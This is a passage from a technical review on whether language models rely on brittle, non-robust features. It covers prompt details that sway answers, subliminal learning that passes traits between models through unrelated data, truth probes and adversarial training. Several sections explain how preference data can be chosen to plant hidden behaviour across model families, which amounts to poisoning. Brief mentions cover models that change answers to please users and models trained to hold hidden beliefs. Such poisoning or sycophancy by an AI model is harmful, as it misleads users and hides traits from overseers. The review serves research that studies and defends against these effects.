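If irrelevant details pushed factual answers by a fixed amount, most errors would be on facts the model only half knows. A model that gives 90% to the right year for a minor battle would change its answer under a moderate push. The same push probably wouldn't change its answer about the capital of France, though a shift of 10 could overturn even some answers that look very secure.

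But Boix-Adsera and Tessler asked no factual questions, so the size of the effect on such questions is a guess. It could be much smaller, because nothing in a question about 5 and 7 favours either number, and a model may give more weight to a list of animals when it has little other basis for choosing.

Two related experiments used questions with right answers. SECA made wrong answers to exam questions much more likely, though GPT-4o-Mini usually kept its answer. Batorski and colleagues found unrelated instructions that changed a model's accuracy. But neither experiment measured whether many weak details add up.

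One could test this by putting the same stories and lists before true and false statements that a language model judges with varying confidence. If the additive model fitted as well and the shifts were as large as before, the table above would predict which judgements change. If the shifts shrank as confidence rose, well-known facts would be even safer than the table suggests.

### Which details transfer between models

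Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested whether the prompts transfer among the 16 open models without reasoning. They gave the two extreme prompts found on one model to a second model and checked whether its log-odds came out in the same order. The order matched for most pairs of models, especially pairs from the same family.

This test is lenient because two unrelated models would agree half the time by chance, and a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. Animal lists passed it significantly more often than chance, as did some story wordings and attached records. Typing errors did not transfer.

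Some of the animal lists have a theme that a person can recognise. On the moral question, the list that led Qwen2.5-32B to answer "no" includes a penguin, a red panda and a humpback whale, while the list for "yes" includes a rat, a viper, a locust and a hornet. Likeable animals seem to go with refusing to cause harm, and pests with accepting it. The list that made Phi-4 say it was conscious includes a chimpanzee, a dolphin and an orca, which people often describe as intelligent. Models trained on similar text would plausibly share these associations.

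A doubled letter in "winding" has no apparent bearing on morality. Models differ in how they split a misspelled word into tokens, which may be why the effects of typing errors don't carry over from one model to another. In this respect, typing errors resemble the noise that fooled one image classifier but not others.

The number question fits this pattern less well. The list that made Gemini 3 Flash choose 5 begins with a shark, a cardinal, an emu and a sloth, and has no obvious connection with the number. The overall result for animals suggests that the number lists found on open models still transfer. If they do, and are just as hard to interpret, then those models share some associations that people can't easily see.

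### Whether the details are features

Boix-Adsera and Tessler compare this transfer to the transfer of adversarial images. They suggest that hypnotic prompts "are not bugs, they are features", because each detail may be weakly correlated with one of the answers "in some ground truth sense". They say this theory needs further research.

Their experiments can't confirm it, because a useful feature has to correlate with the right answer and these questions have no right answer. A weaker claim is plausible for some of the animals. In training text, mentions of vermin may occur with approval of killing more often than mentions of pandas do. That association would help a model predict what people write but not state facts, and it wouldn't explain the typing errors.

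The experiments also don't show reliance. Like a user's mistaken opinion, the details are additions to a question that is complete without them.

However, unlike the paraphrase attacks, the additive model gives every detail a score that can be applied to text the language model has never answered. Researchers could use factual questions to estimate scores for common words and phrasings. They could then check whether, in ordinary questions that people have asked, the details that push the language model towards "yes" occur more often when the true answer is "yes". If so, those details would be useful features, identified without using the language model's answers to the questions being studied. Researchers could then test whether the language model relies on these features by replacing them with neutral wording and measuring the loss of accuracy.

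The classifier in the toy problem answers by adding up the log-odds from many weak cues. The close fit of the additive model suggests that language models do something similar with irrelevant details, which makes this part of the toy problem more realistic. It remains to be tested whether they also do this with the parts of a question that bear on the answer.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

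Boix-Adsera and Tessler describe their effect as a counterpart of subliminal learning, in which weak effects add up over many training examples instead of within one prompt. In the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, a student model acquires a teacher model's preference for cats by training on number sequences that the teacher generated.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect doesn't require LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, contrary to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. With 25,800 sequences, a student named the cat 3% of the time when all its weights were trained, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest possible LoRA update. But with 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times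 was a poor substitute for new ones.

Their explanation is that a love of cats is a simple change to a model. A student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the sequences. When the examples are numerous or the weights are restricted, the student can more easily reproduce the teacher's general tendencies, including its love of cats.

Later work extended the effect from preferences to skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can pick up an improved ability to count letters, although the result is sensitive to the exact set-up. Feng and colleagues repeated this with a teacher they had trained to count letters, which raised its accuracy on new counting questions from 10% to 93%. Students trained only on its answers to ordinary instructions also became better at counting.

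The right answer in letter counting varies from question to question, so a constant push towards one answer can't explain the improvement. This makes a relabelling experiment on true and false statements look somewhat more promising. But a single procedure works for every counting question, while knowing one fact about history usually doesn't help with another.

### Why a shared base points to the model

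Feng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, had it write a million number sequences, and trained two student models on them. The student that started from the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The other student, Llama-3.1-8B, from a different developer, named it in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Cloud and colleagues had also found that transfer through numbers largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model.

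If the sequences contained a pattern connected with cats in general, any capable model should be able to learn it. Both students saw the same numbers, so the difference in what they learned must come from the students. The most natural explanation is that the connection between those numbers and cats lies in Qwen's weights. The prompt about cats changes Qwen's internal state, and as a side effect some numbers become slightly more likely. A student with the same weights can reproduce that tendency by changing its internal state in the same way, which also makes it favour cats. In a model with different weights, the same tendency may correspond to a change unrelated to cats.

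One weakness of the comparison is that Llama 3.1 may learn poorly from any teacher, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found no subliminal learning in that model at all. A cleaner experiment would also use sequences from a Llama teacher and test whether each student learns best from a teacher in its own model family.

Studies of the mechanism nevertheless support the explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students learn the teacher's steering vector, an internal direction that produces the trait when added to the activations. Such a direction has meaning only within a particular set of weights. The learned connection can even depend on the text around the question. In one test, a Qwen student trained with its usual system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite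 animals, but the rate fell to 13% without that prompt.

In a toy experiment adapted from Cloud and colleagues, Feng and colleagues separate the role of the data from that of the model even more clearly. The teacher is a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with three extra outputs that its training ignores. The student starts from the same initial weights and is trained only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training includes no digits or labels, but it learns to classify digits. The noise contains no information about digits, so the student must learn to classify them from what the teacher's outputs reveal about the teacher's weights.

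Subliminal prompting has a related effect without any training: an unrelated word or number in a prompt shifts a model's stated preference. One explanation is token entanglement, in which certain tokens, such as "owl" and a particular number, become more likely together. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) notes that some models store a number as one token and others as several. In two Qwen models, an apparent reversal of the relationship between animals and numbers disappeared when the numbers compared were the same length. The way a model splits text into tokens can therefore affect both the link between an animal and a number and the measurement of that link.

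The number sequences contain a trace of the teacher's prompt, but finding it requires the model that wrote them. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, the prompt with which this model best predicts the sequences is the one that produced them. Their method searches for that prompt, and in 18 of 20 runs it found one that named the right animal. GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing example sequences and scores for its earlier attempts, including one that described "a strict numeric puzzle solver", but it never named the animal in 20 runs.

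### Data that affect many models

Ordinary language can carry hidden effects further than numbers can. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started from existing preference data, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred reply r⁺ and a rejected reply r⁻. For an instruction s, such as an order to answer in Spanish, they gave each example the score

[log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)].

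The score is positive if the instruction strengthens the model's preference for r⁺. Most examples have nothing to do with the instruction and score close to zero, but the effects of training on the highest-scoring ones can add up to a large change. Students trained on the selected data began to answer in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. The effects also transferred across model families. Lecture notes on this work by Syla and Li (2026) interpret such transfer as a sign of shared structure between models, since a quirk of the scoring model would not be expected to affect another model.

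Part of the transfer through language may come from meaning that a careful reader could notice. Feng and colleagues examined a different language dataset, from a teacher that favoured Catholicism. Other researchers had filtered it to remove any sign of this preference, but about one example in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A newer model rejected about half of the sampled examples with such words and 2% of the others. After stricter filtering with that model, students named Catholicism about half as often, though this was a single run.

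The Spanish result is harder to explain by leftover hints, because the selected examples were all in English. It is a better candidate than the number sequences for a pattern in the data that human readers miss and that affects many models. But the evaluation only counted how many replies were in Spanish and did not check whether they were true.

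## How internal representations of truth respond to surface changes

Researchers use probes to test whether altering a question changes what a model represents as true, since a false answer alone doesn't show this. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used probes to argue that the representation itself breaks down when a statement looks unfamiliar. If they are right, a model's knowledge depends on surface wording in a way that its answers to ordinary questions would not show.

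### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers collect statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and run each one through the model. At a chosen layer they record the activations at one token, usually the last. This gives a list h of several thousand numbers. A linear probe turns the list into a score between 0 and 1,

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

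Training the probe adjusts the weights w and the constant b, but not the model itself, until true statements tend to score high and false ones low. The weights w define a direction in the model's internal representations, which researchers often call a truth direction. A non-linear probe replaces the formula with a small neural network.

The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 1 means every true statement scores higher than every false one. An AUC of 0 also means perfect separation, but with every false statement scoring higher.

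In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained non-linear probes on simple statements about six topics, including cities and animals, and found that a language model's activations separated true from false statements. The same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a linear probe was enough, and that a direction that separated true from false statements in one set also separated them in others.

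A truth probe might only have learned how true and false statements tend to be worded. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this by training classifiers on the wording alone, and they did little better than chance on most of the datasets. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated translations from Spanish, these classifiers scored 0.50, while Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of Llama 2. Those probes were therefore using more than the surface wording.

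### Making statements unfamiliar

Haller and colleagues tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They used Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, and question-and-answer pairs from three benchmarks: MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. They then altered the text in five ways:

- one to five typing errors at random positions;
- stray punctuation marks, from one every 25 characters to one every 5;
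- negation, which turns a true statement into a false one and the reverse;
- unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have";
- machine translation into French and Spanish.

The separation between true and false statements was measured with a linear probe, a non-linear probe, and P(True). For P(True), the model is given six worked examples and then classifies a statement as (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B.

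To put the alterations on a common scale, the researchers used perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Text that resembles the training data should have low perplexity. The researchers could check this for OLMo because its training data is public. Across versions of the simple statements, perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often the statements' six-token sequences appeared in that data.

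On the unaltered simple statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as perplexity rose on all four datasets and for most models. The separation between true and false statements was no more stable on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in a standard test.

### What retraining the probe rules out

A probe trained on clean text might fail on misspelled text because it had learned a poor rule, even if the model still represented truth well. To check for this, Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version of the data. The new probes also did badly, so the researchers concluded that the problem was in the model's representation.

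This improves on testing an old probe on new text, but the probing method could still explain part of the result. Haller and colleagues chose the layer for each probe using the unaltered statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a model needs a few more layers to process misspelled words, the truth may become readable only after the layer they probed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar delay for harder statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated true from false statements of simple fact almost perfectly in early to middle layers, but worked well on arithmetic statements only in much later layers. A fairer test would choose the layer again for each alteration.

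Retraining a probe can also hide a cue that an alteration reverses, as the results for negation show. Haller and colleagues found that negation did not harm either kind of probe. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had reported that existing truth probes fail to generalise in basic ways. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated statements. The two results are compatible because Levinstein and Herrmann tested the existing probes, while Haller and colleagues trained new ones.

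Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the AUC on negated statements was close to 0, so the probes scored true statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. They had probably learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, which is a good guide to truth only in statements without "not". In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement. A new probe trained only on negated statements would turn an AUC of 0 into an AUC of 1 by flipping its sign, so its score would not reveal the reversal.

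Negation changes the right answer, so it isn't a permitted change, but a permitted change that consistently reversed a cue would have the same effect. Separation after retraining measures how much information about truth remains in the activations, whereas a feature is non-robust if a permitted change breaks its original correlation with the right answer.

### Translation

Translation lowered the AUC more than its effect on perplexity would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on the simple statements, the AUC fell considerably while perplexity hardly rose. Haller and colleagues suggest that representations of truth can degrade even when the text stays fairly familiar to the model.

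An alternative explanation is that perplexity is a poor way to compare languages. It is averaged per token, and tokenizers tend to split words into more pieces in languages they were not mainly built for. A word with a probability of 1 in 100 has a perplexity of 100 as a single token, but only 10 if it is split into two tokens with the same combined probability. French and Spanish statements could therefore be less familiar to the model than their perplexity suggests. Some of the machine translations may also have been wrong.

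Later work with more languages found a much smaller effect. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the same 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages, and trained a linear probe for each language. The probes' average AUC was 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. The models' own verdicts declined more outside English. Llama-3B's verdicts on Arabic claims had an AUC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, while a probe on the same model reached 0.871.

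Ahmad and colleagues then shifted and rotated the Arabic activations at a few layers to align them with the English ones, without changing the model's weights. The AUC of the verdicts rose to 0.841. The Arabic activations already contained the information, but in a form that the rest of the network couldn't use.

Differences in method could explain why the two studies disagree. Ahmad and colleagues asked the model for a verdict and read the activations where the answer would begin, while Haller and colleagues probed the last token of a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to judge correctness changes its truth directions and can help probes generalise across factual tasks. Ahmad and colleagues didn't include French or Spanish, so their result isn't a direct test, but it shows that translation doesn't always destroy a model's representation of truth.

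### Why MMLU has two slopes

Haller and colleagues summarise each decline with the slope of a line fitted to AUC against perplexity. For the non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, they report a slope of −1.76 for MMLU in one analysis and −0.53 in another. The slopes for P(True) differ by a similar amount, at −1.95 and −0.59.

The explanation seems to be that the two analyses used different questions. The first covered 11 of the 57 MMLU topics, which the researchers chose to save computation. Three of these were high-school history, where the questions quote passages that make them about ten times as long as those in the other eight topics. The three history topics have slopes of −1.80 to −2.04, while the other eight average −0.73. The second analysis apparently used all 57 topics, whose slopes average −0.79, so the history questions counted for much less. (Pooling the questions and fitting one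 line gives a different number from averaging the slopes, so these averages match the direction of the gap and not its exact size.)

Haller and colleagues' slopes can differ between equally robust topics, so history questions need not contain more fragile knowledge. They call the slopes standardised, but some are as low as −5.30. If they had standardised both quantities, a slope with one predictor would equal the correlation and could not go below −1, so the slopes must still depend on the scale of perplexity.

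Suppose noise doubles the perplexity of every text and lowers every probe's AUC by 5 points. A topic whose perplexity rises from 5 to 10 loses 1 point per unit of perplexity, while a topic whose perplexity rises from 20 to 40 loses 0.25 points per unit. Judged by slope, the second topic looks four times as robust, although both lost the same amount of AUC.

The MMLU topics often follow this pattern. Professional medicine has the lowest perplexity, 5.0, and the steepest slope, −2.25. The three topics with the highest perplexity, from 19 to 21, have slopes between −0.20 and −0.44. Haller and colleagues were surprised that more familiar topics weren't more robust, and concluded that adding training data on a topic may not help. The scale of the slope could explain at least part of that finding. Comparing AUC before and after the same alteration would avoid the problem.

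### Why the largest model looked worst

The same difficulty affects comparisons between models, and it complicates the result for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study.

| Model | Non-linear probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

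*Slopes on the simple true and false statements, as Haller and colleagues report them.*

The 70B model was by far the least robust of the three Llama models when measured with probes, but slightly the most robust when measured by its own judgement. Differences in perplexity can't explain why the two methods disagree, because both use the same perplexities. Typing errors usually raise a larger model's perplexity less, so the same loss of AUC would give a steeper slope with either method.

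A more likely cause is the choice of layers. For every model except the smallest, Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from the end, and the last. In the 8B model, which has 32 layers, these span the upper half of the network. In the 70B model, which has 80, they fall between 20% and 35% of the way up, with no others until about 90%. Ahmad and colleagues found that in languages other than English, probes in the lowest 30% of a network had an average AUC of 0.76, compared with about 0.90 higher up. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose layer 33 for a 70B Llama model because probes generalised best there. Haller and colleagues did not test that layer.

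The figures for Gemma 3 4B, which the researchers describe as the most robust model, are also doubtful. Its linear slope was 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00. A constant AUC could mean that the representation is perfectly stable, but a linear probe that never worked would also produce one. Haller and colleagues excluded Llama 3.2 1B from their comparison of model sizes for a related reason: its AUC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall.

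Other evidence also suggests that larger models are easier to probe. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four did better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie. The probes did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and Cooney didn't test misspelled or reworded text. Still, the improvement on prompted lies is hard to reconcile with a general decline in the quality of truth representations as models grow.

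### One truth direction or several

If models had a single internal direction for truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on all the others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained only on simple statements generalised well to logical combinations of statements and to short question answering. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), however, found that probes for different tasks pointed in nearly unrelated directions and often failed to transfer, although probes did transfer among three sets of factual questions.

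Part of this disagreement comes from how researchers compare directions. The usual measure, cosine similarity, treats every dimension alike, even though activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first dimension and 0.1 along the second, the second dimension barely affects the probes' scores, which have a correlation of 0.998.

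Ying and colleagues measured the similarity between probes with each dimension weighted by how much the data vary along it. This weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the unweighted measure. Nearly orthogonal probes can therefore pick up much of the same information.

Their own experiments support a middle position. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four, but almost completely failed to detect cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user (AUC about 0.55). A single probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind, so a general direction existed that training on a narrow dataset had failed to find.

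*Truth is universal*, published by Bürger and colleagues in 2024, proposed a similar answer for negation. They found one direction that tracks truth in general and another that reverses when a statement contains "not". Using both, they distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Poulis and colleagues found that the relative strength of the two directions varies by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reversing direction dominates in early layers, the two are about equally strong at layer 12 (the layer Bürger and colleagues studied), and the general direction dominates in later layers.

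Probes can also fail to transfer because they learn shortcuts in their training data, such as a tendency for correct answers to be shorter. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and training the probe to detect whether the word was right. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with a right and a wrong word, so the probe could not use the answer's length or style to predict whether the word was right.

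They trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on two others, using three small models. The new probes beat conventional ones in five of the six tests, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.74. The conventional probes had often done better on the original questions, as one would expect if they relied on shortcuts there. The two kinds of probe also used different tokens, which may explain some of the difference in performance, and an AUC of 0.57 is close to chance. But the pattern fits Ying and colleagues' finding that a failed probe is weak evidence of a missing representation.

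Levinstein and Herrmann go further, arguing that even if language models have beliefs, these methods are unlikely to measure them, for both conceptual and empirical reasons. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* concedes that a truth probe probably captures an overlap between facts and what people widely accept, and the two can't be told apart on a dataset of simple facts.

None of these later studies repeated Haller and colleagues' experiment with the same alterations, although several cite it. The closest test of rewording is in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), where a probe was trained on original answers to TruthfulQA questions. Its AUC on reworded answers to new questions was 0.926, about 7% lower than on the originals. But the rewordings only added openings such as "Simply put" to the same answer, a much smaller change than scrambling the word order.

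### Random noise and worst-case changes

A decline under random noise is only weak evidence that a model relies on non-robust features. A feature's robustness is defined by the most damaging permitted change, whereas random typing errors test only typical changes.

A classifier that depends on brittle cues can stay almost as accurate under random noise, as it can under an ordinary paraphrase. In the toy problem, shifting each of the hundred weak cues by 0.4 in a random direction lowers the accuracy of their average only from 97.7% to 96.8%, because the shifts mostly cancel. When an adversary shifts every cue by 0.4 against the label, accuracy falls to 2.3%.

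Enough random noise harms robust cues too. A person can tell a dog from a cat in light fog but not in thick fog, and that failure doesn't show that people rely on brittle patterns. A punctuation mark every five characters breaks up nearly every word in a statement, so the model has to reconstruct the words before it can judge whether the statement is true. Some typing errors also change the meaning. One wrong letter turns "Iran" into "Iraq", which can make a true statement false.

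If noise makes the words harder to recover, we would expect the gradual decline that Haller and colleagues observed. The decline is also compatible with reliance on brittle patterns in the wording, and their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

A worst-case test would start with a probe that works well on ordinary statements. Researchers would search for the one or two typing errors in each statement that push the probe's score furthest in the wrong direction, keeping only alterations that readers judge harmless. An AUC well below 0.5 on the altered statements would show that small changes that don't affect meaning can reverse the internal direction's relation to truth. Researchers would then need to test the same alterations on probes trained on other data and on other models. If the alterations worked only on the original probe, they would have exploited a quirk of that probe,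 much like image noise that causes errors in only one classifier.

### Poor separation and false answers

Even if a model's representation of truth collapsed under typing errors, its answers would not necessarily become false. Haller and colleagues measured how well true and false statements separate after being altered, but they used benchmark answers only to the original questions and didn't report how often the model answered altered questions wrongly.

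The two can differ partly because AUC compares statements about different subjects, while a model answering a question compares possible answers to that one question. Suppose the right answer to each question always scores 1 point higher than the wrong one, but unfamiliar wording adds the same random amount to both scores, with a standard deviation of 5 across questions. A randomly chosen true statement then scores higher than a false statement from another question only 55.6% of the time, so the AUC is close to chance even though the right answer still scores higher within every question.

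A model may also use information that a probe misses. On the simple statements, the 70B model's own judgement declined about a quarter as fast as the non-linear probe's AUC, so the probe did not capture everything the model used to judge them.

It is well documented that a model can answer badly even when probes of its internal representations separate true statements from false ones well. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with answers on negated statements about geography, in six open models before and after their training as assistants. Before that training, the probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every model. But the answers of OLMo 2 7B had an AUC of only 0.71, and those of Apertus 1.5 8B had an AUC of 0.27, meaning they tended to rank false statements above true ones. (These AUCs are converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores.) Both models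 answered "False" almost every time. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, their AUCs rose to 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

To find the source of the improvement, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the original ones. By the middle of the network, copying only the activations at the tokens after the statement was enough to correct the answers. In OLMo 2, copying the activations for the statement itself a few layers earlier also produced most of the improvement, so fine-tuning had partly changed how that model represents negation. In Apertus, fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model uses its representations.

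A direction that separates true from false statements may play no part in producing a model's answers. Ying and colleagues tested this by pushing a model's activations along the directions they had found. Pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in right answers, but pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The model may therefore not rely on the general direction, even though it predicts truth across many subjects.

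Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by studying paraphrases that make a model answer falsely. They could take the ones SECA finds, keep those that human readers accept as faithful, and check whether a good truth probe still favours the right answer after the model has switched to the wrong one. If it does, the rewording has interfered with how the model turns its internal representation into an answer. If the probe switches too, researchers could copy activations from the original question into the reworded one, layer by layer, to find where the two begin to differ and which words are responsible.

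## Robust training and its effect on factual accuracy

Robust training is a more direct test than probing of whether a model relies on brittle patterns, because it discourages the model from using any feature that a permitted change to the input can reverse. If the model's true answers depended on such features, robust training should lower its accuracy on ordinary questions.

### The min-max objective

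Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, written θ, to reduce the average loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts the label y for an input x. Robust training reduces the loss under the worst permitted change instead:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

In practice, training alternates between searching for the change δ that raises the loss most for each input and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. The search has to start again after each adjustment because the new weights have different weaknesses.

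The toy problem with one strong cue and a hundred weak ones shows how robust training penalises non-robust features. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight w and adds up the results. An adversary who can shift every number by 0.4 can lower the total by 0.4w for each number the classifier uses. The strong cue adds 0.8w in favour of the right label on average, so it is still worth using. A weak cue adds only 0.2w, which is less than the adversary can take away. Robust training therefore sets the weights of the weak cues to zero, which has the same effect as deleting them. Ordinary accuracy falls from 98.8% to 90%, and accuracy under attack is also 90%. Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for a standard type of linear classifier.

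The result depends on the strength of the adversary. If the adversary can shift each number by only 0.1 during training, a weak cue keeps half its value and the classifier still uses all hundred. Its ordinary accuracy barely falls, to about 98%, but a shift of 0.4 still makes it wrong more than 80% of the time. So a small loss of accuracy is informative only if the training also made the model robust to changes it hadn't seen.

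### What robust training costs image classifiers

Tsipras and colleagues found that robust training improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training images, particularly of handwritten digits, apparently because the altered images served as extra data. With full training sets, robust training lowered that accuracy, and training against stronger adversaries lowered it further.

Robust training still reduces the accuracy of image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same network design, or of a similar design where no accuracy figure had been published for the same one.

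| Images and permitted change | Robust models | Mean accuracy gap, same or similar design | Mean accuracy gap, same design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per pixel value | 98 | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per pixel value | 38 | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per pixel value | 30 | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

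Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points. The first row uses the same limit as Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, where robust training lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The figures for the ordinary models come from other projects with their own training data and methods, so robust training may not explain all of each gap.

Losing accuracy doesn't always make a model more robust. ReBAT, a robust training method, has an optional setting with a stronger adversary. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that this setting lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.1% to 77.6%, while accuracy under a standard set of attacks rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%. The 4.5-point drop therefore shouldn't be attributed to the removal of brittle cues.

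Robust classifiers also have advantages. Tsipras and colleagues used the gradient to see which pixels most affect the loss. In robust classifiers, these pixels tended to follow shapes and edges that people recognise, while in ordinary ones they looked like noise. Logan Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2019 that images with similar internal representations in a robust classifier usually look similar to people too. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues found that robust ImageNet classifiers often did better than ordinary ones after further training on new tasks, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. Some brittle cues that help on one set of images may therefore be of little use on others.

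### The prediction for language models

If a language model's true answers depend on non-robust features, robust training should lower its accuracy on unaltered factual questions, and the cues it still uses should be easier for people to interpret. Researchers could test the second prediction by finding the words that most affect a model's answers before and after robust training, then asking people which words ought to matter. None of the studies below did this, so they provide evidence only about accuracy.

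Accuracy is not a sensitive measure of how much a model relies on non-robust features. If robust training stopped the imaginary Model B from using its brittle pattern, the log-odds for Biden would fall from 5 to 1, but the model would still name Biden. Benchmark accuracy would fall only on questions where the model had needed the brittle pattern to answer correctly. Comparing the log-odds of right answers before and after training would be more sensitive.

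### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Searching for the worst prompt at every training step is slow, because tokens can't change gradually. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) perturbs the embeddings instead, which are numbers that a search can adjust smoothly. The purpose is to make models refuse harmful requests, so only the side effects matter here. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) writes the loss for this kind of training in two parts:

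- the adversarial loss, −E[ log p(safe reply | altered request) + log(1 − p(harmful reply | altered request)) ];
- the utility loss, −E[ log p(good reply | ordinary request) ].

The 2024 paper reports that five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters kept their general usefulness. This is weak evidence about factual accuracy, because the training includes a utility loss meant to prevent a decline, which could repair any damage from the adversarial part. A variant that needs no utility data also preserved usefulness, so it is less likely that the utility loss was masking major damage. But the perturbations push the model towards harmful replies, and a model could learn to resist them without changing how it answers a question about history.

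Embeddings also have no natural limit on how far an adversary may change them. Kuratov and colleagues fitted a whole book passage into a single vector, so a loose limit would let the adversary replace the question with a different one. A tight limit may exclude the embeddings of every other real wording.

A related approach perturbs activations in the middle layers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes this as a way to act on the model's representations as well as its input. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, adapted this method to paraphrases. In Llama-2-13B-chat, they measured how far each paraphrase of a request moved the activations at the last token. The paraphrase that produced the worst reply tended to move them further than usual, and the distance correlated at 0.36 with the drop in quality.

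Fu and Barez therefore look for the largest perturbation that hardly changes the loss on the desired reply:

maximise ‖δ(x)‖ subject to |L(with δ) − L(without δ)| ≤ ε

The model is then trained with that perturbation in place. On a set of 100 requests with ten paraphrases each, this raised the worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's reply to one from GPT-4, so it measures general quality rather than factual accuracy.

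The limit on the loss is meant to preserve the meaning of the request, but it also excludes the changes that matter most for truthfulness. A perturbation that turned a true answer into a false one would raise the loss sharply, so the search would penalise it. The method therefore trains on large changes that do little harm, rather than on the most harmful permitted change, as the min-max objective requires. Even with a full set of factual scores, we could learn little about non-robust features from this method.

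### Consistency training

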